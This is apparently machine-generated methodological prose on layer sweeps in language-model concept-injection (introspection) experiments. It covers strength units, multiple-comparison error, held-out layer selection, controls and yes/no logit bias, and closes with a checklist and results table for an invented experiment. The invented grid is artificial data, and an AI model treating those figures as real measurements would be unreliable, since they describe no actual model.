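A layer sweep doesn't require transcoders or a search through attention heads, so it will probably remain the first experiment on a new self-report task. It can show at which layers an injection works and whether these differ between two tasks, but not how many mechanisms are involved. The comparison between tasks is only valid if injection strengths are comparable across layers and the difference between the peaks is larger than chance would produce.

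### Units of strength

Lindsey multiplies the raw concept vector by a strength, so the size of the added vector relative to the activation depends on the lengths of the concept vector and the activation, which both change from layer to layer. Suppose the concept vector has length 10 at layer 10, where activations have length 20, and length 60 at layer 40, where activations have length 400. A strength of 2 then adds a vector as long as the activation at layer 10, but less than a third as long at layer 40. If the intervention works better at layer 10, the reason may be the layer itself or just that the added vector is larger relative to the activation.

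Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how raw units can contribute to a false finding. They steered five Qwen3 models of different sizes towards concepts such as Paris, using a fixed layer and raw strength, and scored the probability of a target word. Larger models seemed easier to steer. But the raw vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's, with no clear relation to model size, so the same raw strength was a different relative strength in each model. Correcting any one of the unit, the score, or the choice of layer and strength made the trend disappear.

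Zou and colleagues avoid raw units by shrinking the concept vector to length 1 and multiplying it by the length of the activation at the token they alter:

h → h + α × (length of h) × v̂

Here v̂ is the vector of length 1. Rubin and colleagues use one scale for the whole layer:

h → h + α × r(L) × v̂

Rubin and colleagues compute r(L) as the median activation length over the words of nine sentences, in a prompt with no injection. They use a median because a few tokens with extremely long activations hardly affect it. In both formulas, a strength of 1 adds a vector about as long as a typical activation. The formula from Zou and colleagues gives every token the same relative push, while Rubin and colleagues add an identical vector to every word of the sentence, so words with longer activations get a smaller relative push.

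Rubin and colleagues warn that pushes of equal relative size need not disrupt the model equally. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain why. They measure disruption by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the injection leaves the model's next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they change. For a small push of length c along a direction v̂,

KL ≈ ½ × c² × (v̂ᵀFv̂)

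The matrix F describes how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in each direction. If v̂ᵀFv̂ is four times as large at layer 40 as at layer 20, a push of the same length causes four times the divergence at layer 40, and halving its length there would make the divergence equal. Luo and colleagues adjust the length of every vector until the average divergence on unrelated prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour they want to measure.

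Equal divergence also has a drawback in a self-report sweep. A bread vector added near the end of the model changes the output mainly by making "bread" more likely, which is also what the naming task measures. Holding divergence constant would therefore weaken late injections because they produce the effect being studied. No unit seems to be neutral for every task, so a paper should report the typical lengths of the vectors and activations at each layer to let readers convert between units.

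A sweep also needs to test several strengths at each layer. Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering first increased with strength and then declined, even when strength was measured in relative units. At a single strength, one layer may be near its maximum effect while another is already past its own.

### Sampling error and the luckiest cell

Claude Opus 4.1 reported and named the injected thought on about 20% of trials at its best setting, which is 10 successes in 50. The 95% interval for such a result runs from about 11% to 33%. Wilson's formula gives this interval, with p = 0.2, n = 50 and z = 1.96:

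[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The formula assumes that the experimenter chose the setting in advance. In a sweep, the setting reported as best is usually the one that scored highest, so chance has probably raised its score.

Suppose an experimenter tests 20 layers at four strengths, which makes 80 cells, with 50 trials in each. Suppose also that the true success rate is 10% in every cell, so that no layer is better than any other. A given cell then has only a 2.5% chance of 10 or more successes. But the chance that at least one of the 80 cells reaches 10 is

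1 − 0.9755⁸⁰ ≈ 0.86

The best cell would most likely show 10 or 11 successes (20% to 22%), and in almost a quarter of such sweeps it would show 12 or more. So even when the true rate is the same at every layer, the observed rate at the best layer can be twice as high.

Noise alone is still a poor explanation of the Claude results. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one, so its true rate of false claims is probably below 4%. A false claim would also have to name the right concept to count as a success. So 10 successes in any cell of the grid would be very unlikely if injections had no effect.

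The false positives show that the effect is real, but not that the peak is in the right place. The shape of the curve is more useful for that. The cells come from separate trials, so a cell that scored high by luck would usually have neighbours with ordinary scores. Lindsey instead describes effects that cover a range of layers, and strengths 2 and 4 did about equally well in the injected-thought task. The naming task also had the same best layer in a separate set of trials. Luck can still decide which layer scores highest within a broad peak, so the true maximum may be a few layers away.

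Running more trials doesn't help much if they reuse the same few concepts or positions. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B named a particular position on 38.0% of 1.62 million trials. Treating these trials as independent gives an interval from 37.9% to 38.1%. But the trials used only ten positions, and when they resampled the positions, the interval widened to between 32.3% and 42.6%, which they call deliberately conservative. Detection tasks need the same resampling over concepts, because Gemma 3 27B always detects some concepts and never detects others.

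### Comparing two best layers

The most direct way to compare two peaks is to bootstrap their positions. The experimenter draws a new set of concepts from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates both curves from the trials with those concepts. They record the difference between the two tasks' best layers, then repeat the whole procedure 10,000 times. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the peaks probably differ. Both tasks should use the same drawn concepts, because a concept that is easy in one task may also be easy in the other. When a curve is nearly flat, its best layer will vary widely between draws, which shows that the sweep did not locate a peak.

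A test of the task-by-layer interaction addresses a slightly different question, which is whether moving the injection affects the two tasks differently. For tasks A and B and two layers, it measures

interaction = [A(later layer) − A(earlier layer)] − [B(later layer) − B(earlier layer)]

The interaction is zero if moving the injection changes both scores by the same amount. A nonzero interaction can be misleading when the tasks start from different scores. If naming improves from 40% to 60% and acceptance of a prefilled word from 10% to 15%, the interaction is 15 percentage points, although the later layer is better for both tasks and multiplies both scores by 1.5. Multiplying both scores by the same factor cannot produce a crossover, in which the later layer is better for one task and worse for the other. The experimenter should therefore also test the change in each score separately, as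 Shallice's stricter test requires.

A paper should also list the layers that are statistically tied with the best one. With 50 trials per layer, this list can be surprisingly long. If the best layer scores 20% and another scores 8%, the difference is 12 points, with a margin of about 13 points either way:

12 ± 1.96 × √(20 × 80/50 + 8 × 92/50) ≈ 12 ± 13

A layer with less than half the best score is thus still statistically tied with the best layer. An experimenter needs about 200 trials at each layer to have an 80% chance of distinguishing true rates of 20% and 10%. Testing the same concepts at both layers and comparing the results concept by concept can reduce this number. Raj makes a similar paired comparison, between each steered answer and the unsteered answer to the same question.

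### Choosing the layer on separate data

The simplest way to avoid reporting a layer that scored well by chance is to choose the layer on one set of data and measure its score on another. Zou and colleagues tested every layer of each model at eight strengths, with 1,000 calibration trials for each combination. They chose the most accurate combination and broke ties by the average probability of the correct position, then in favour of the lower strength and the earlier layer. The selected strengths were 3 for Qwen3 4B, 6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 5 for Gemma 3 12B, all at very early layers. The test prompts contained none of the candidate tokens used for calibration.

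Using more calibration trials also makes the choice itself depend less on luck. Qwen has 36 layers, so the search covered 288 combinations. If all of them had a true rate of 10%, the highest measured rate would typically be about 13%, compared with at least 20% in the example with 50 trials per cell.

Raj's results suggest that selection does little harm when the effects are strong. He chose the settings on validation data, then fixed them before testing them on new questions. Across 109 settings, the average gain was 0.125 on the validation data and 0.124 on the new questions.

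Wu and colleagues show the opposite risk, that of fixing a layer in advance without data. They first picked a layer two thirds of the way through each model, and the share of concepts that passed their tests varied between 25% and 88% across Qwen3 models. When they instead chose the layer and strength using some of the concepts and tested the rest, the share was between 71% and 100%, and every model's best layer was at about 80% of its depth.

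Rubin and colleagues had three sets of trials. They chose the injection layer and strength using two sets and measured the score on the third, repeating this until each set had supplied one test score. Because they also used each set to choose the settings for the other two tests, they warn readers not to treat the error bars as if they came from three independent experiments.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges another weakness in how it chose layers, since choosing one after seeing favourable results could introduce bias. It reports results for Gemma 2 27B from layer 22 instead of layer 34 because the behaviour under study appeared more often there, and it uses layer 33 for Llama 3.3 70B because the results were clearer. Choosing layers this way is reasonable when studying whether a behaviour exists, but it would be a serious flaw when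 studying where the behaviour peaks.

### Controls at every layer and strength

Most controls belong in every cell of the grid, because the effects they rule out can also change with the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the general push towards "yes" was strong at layer 0 and gone by layer 8. A control run only at the best layer can't show whether the whole curve reflects bias.

Trials without an injection do not depend on the layer, so one set can serve the whole grid, but it has to be large. Zou and colleagues ran 180,000 injected trials per model for their main comparison but estimated false positive rates from only 180 prompts. Qwen's rate was 10.6%, with an interval from 7% to 16%. Measuring the baseline is also safer than relying on the theoretical chance rate. When Rubin and colleagues injected nothing, a probe on a trained model still "located" an injection on 14.3% of trials, where chance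 is 11.1%. They could not explain this, and drew no conclusion from that experiment about how training changes the spread of a disturbance.

**Random vectors of equal length** test whether any injection of that size would have the same effect. Qwen reported a position on 3.4% of trials with random vectors and 3.3% with no injection, which is strong evidence that the vector's length alone does not produce Qwen's reports.

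But a random vector is an easy control to beat. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost at right angles to any given vector, so it resembles nothing the model normally represents. Luo and colleagues therefore also built control vectors from the same examples as the real one, but randomly chose which example in each pair counted as positive. In Qwen3 14B, four of these 320 vectors had a larger effect than the real vector. All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, with a cosine above 0.80, where 1 means an identical direction. Controls this similar to the real vector can't show much about whether its effect is specific.

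In concept injection, the vector for another concept is a good intermediate control. Lindsey used one in the prefill task. A paper that uses this control should report how similar the two concept vectors are at each layer, since this may vary.

**Coherence.** The experimenter should report the share of coherent answers in each cell and how incoherent ones are counted. If 40 of 100 answers are coherent and 20 of those report an injection, the detection rate is 20% when incoherent answers count as failures, as in Lindsey's study, and 50% when they are left out, as in Lederman and Mahowald's. At layers where injections garble many answers, this choice alone can create or remove a peak.

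**Different answer labels.** A steering vector may favour a label instead of the answer that the label stands for. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with multiple-choice questions about social norms. They computed a vector with the answers labelled A, B and C, then gave the same labels to different answers. The vector favoured the old label more than the old meaning, mainly at later layers. A late peak in a multiple-choice task could therefore come from the labels.

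The concept vectors in a localisation test do not come from labelled answers, but the labels given to the positions still affect the result. Llama 3.1 8B located 71.6% of injections when the ten positions were labelled with the digits 0 to 9 in order, and 27.2% when they were labelled with number words in a shuffled order.

**Separating extraction and injection layers.** An experimenter can extract all vectors at one layer and inject them at many, to separate the effect of the vector's quality from the effect of what the model does with it. Each vector needs rescaling to the typical activation length at the injection layer. If the peak stays where it was in the original sweep, it probably depends on what later layers do with the injection. If the peak moves towards the extraction layer, it depends at least partly on the vector.

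A full grid would take a lot of compute, since 20 layers give 400 combinations of extraction and injection layer before varying the strength. To compare two tasks, it may be enough to extract vectors at each task's best layer and inject both sets at both layers. This is feasible because vectors can work at layers other than the one they came from. *Endogenous Resistance* got better results by injecting directions from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33. But a failure would be hard to interpret, because the direction that represents bread at one layer may represent something else at another.

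### The trouble with yes-or-no questions

Lindsey's control with unrelated questions compares how often the model says yes. Sridharan (2026) objects in a LessWrong post, *Introspection or entropy?*, that this can hide a large bias. An injection directly changes the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits, and the same change can have very different effects on the answer.

Suppose an injection raises the logit of "yes" by 3 relative to "no" on every question. If "no" starts 8 ahead on the control question "Is the Earth flat?", the probability of "yes" increases from 0.03% to 0.7%, so false yeses will still be rare. If "no" starts only 2 ahead on the question about an injected thought, the probability increases from 12% to 73%. The model would seem to detect injections without being biased toward "yes", although the injection shifted the logits by the same amount on both questions.

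Sridharan therefore subtracts the shift on factual questions from the shift on the detection question, across 14 open-weight models, 50 concepts, seven depths and five strengths. The average difference was 0.013, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.16. Individual models ranged from +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for one with 32 billion.

The shifts depended mainly on the model's starting preference between "yes" and "no". Injections moved strong preferences towards the opposite answer. Sridharan concludes that an injection makes the model less certain in general, which looks like detection when the model would normally answer no. To test this, he reversed the questions, asking for example whether the Earth is round and whether this was a control trial with no injection. The averages for individual models were noisy, and some moved in the wrong direction, but across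 questions the shift still depended on the starting preference.

In another test, he asked about one concept while injecting another. If a model can read the content of its state, it should answer yes to "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" more often when the injected vector represents oceans than when it represents masquerades. No model did so to a statistically significant degree.

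These results are a good reason to measure logits, but they do not show that detection is always an illusion. The average over 14 models could be near zero even if detection is real in a few of them, and averaging over depths can hide a single layer at which detection works. The test with mismatched concepts concerns identification. A model that detected only that something was unusual, as Lederman and Mahowald think their models do, would respond equally to both vectors.

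If the starting preference determines much of the shift, subtracting the factual shift is a fair comparison only if both questions start from a similar preference. A better control would use unrelated questions on which the model favors "no" by about as much as it does on the detection question. Questions that people often get wrong may be suitable.

Sridharan also left the vector in place while the model answered. A commenter replied that removing it before the answer reduces the noise in the logits and stops the vector from directly making the concept's name more likely.

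### A checklist, filled in for two tasks

A report of a layer sweep should include at least the items in the table below. The entries describe an invented experiment on a 61-layer model, using Lindsey's naming and prefill tasks. Depth follows Raj's formula, layer ÷ (number of layers − 1), with layers numbered from 0. Some papers divide by the number of layers instead, so the report should also include the formula.

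| Item to report | Naming task | Prefill task |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What word do you think about when you read this line? | Did you mean to say that word? |
| Score | Share of answers closest to the injected concept, out of ten words | Share of answers that accept the prefilled word |
| Baseline | 10% by guessing; 10% measured in 400 trials without an injection | 10% in 400 trials without an injection |
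| Concept vectors | "Tell me about" prompts, minus the average of 100 other words | The same vectors |
| Extraction layer | Same as injection layer; repeated with all vectors from layer 35, then layer 40 | Same |
| Injected tokens | The sentence only; no vector on the question or answer | The sentence only, before the prefilled word |
| Unit of strength | Multiple of the median activation length on the sentence, at each layer | Same |
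| Choice of layer and strength | Made with 100 other concepts | Made with the same 100 concepts |
| Trials per cell | 200, one for each of 200 new concepts | 200, with the same concepts |
| Random vectors of equal length | 9–12% in all cells | 9–11% in all cells |
| Vector for another concept | 8–11% name the intended concept | 8–12% accept the word |
| Unrelated yes-or-no questions | Not needed | "Yes" gains at most 0.2 on "no" in any cell |
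| Coherent answers | At least 96% in all cells | At least 95% in all cells |
| Best layer | 40 (67% depth) | 35 (58% depth) |
| Layers tied with the best | 50 | 30 |

The full grid should accompany the checklist, so that readers can see the height and width of each peak. These are the scores from the 200 new concepts:

| Injection layer (depth) | Naming, strength 0.5 | Naming, strength 1 | Naming, strength 2 | Prefill, strength 0.5 | Prefill, strength 1 | Prefill, strength 2 |
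|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (17%) | 10% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| 20 (33%) | 12% | 18% | 20% | 13% | 18% | 19% |
| 30 (50%) | 16% | 32% | 30% | 19% | 31% | 28% |
| 35 (58%) | 20% | 41% | 37% | 20% | 34% | 27% |
| 40 (67%) | 24% | 52% | 44% | 12% | 15% | 14% |
| 50 (83%) | 22% | 45% | 31% | 10% | 11% | 12% |

At strength 1, moving the injection from layer 35 to layer 40 raises the naming score by 11 points (interval 1 to 21) and lowers acceptance of the prefilled word by 19 points (interval 11 to 27). The interaction is 30 points (interval 17 to 43). If the experimenter resampled the concepts, the best layer for naming would be later than the best layer for the prefill task in about 99% of draws. This is good evidence that the best layers differ, but their exact positions are uncertain, and the sweep tested no layers between 40 and 50. The results with fixed extraction layers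 would show how much of the difference comes from the vectors.

The prefill score at layer 40 is close to a null result. At strength 1, the model accepts the word on 15% of trials with the matching vector and, say, 10% with the vector for another concept. The interval for this 5-point difference is −2 to 12, so any effect at this setting is probably no larger than 12 points. Reporting only that the injection "had no effect" omits this upper limit.

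A null result also needs a positive control. Luo and colleagues showed that a vector for switching from English to French could pass their strict test before they interpreted why another vector failed it. In the invented experiment, the naming task is the positive control. The model named 52% of the concepts injected at layer 40, with the same vectors on the same tokens, so the vectors worked for at least one task. Without that result, the low prefill score might only mean that the vectors were poor.

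The experimenter can therefore conclude that injections at layer 40, at the strengths tested, let this model name a concept but have little or no effect on whether it accepts a prefilled word. They cannot conclude that the model is unable to recognise its intentions, since the same injection works at layer 35. In a real case, OLMo 3 32B located most injections made at layer 0 but far fewer of those made at layer 6. The null result also doesn't show where the components behind the prefill verdict are, and they could be well after layer 40.
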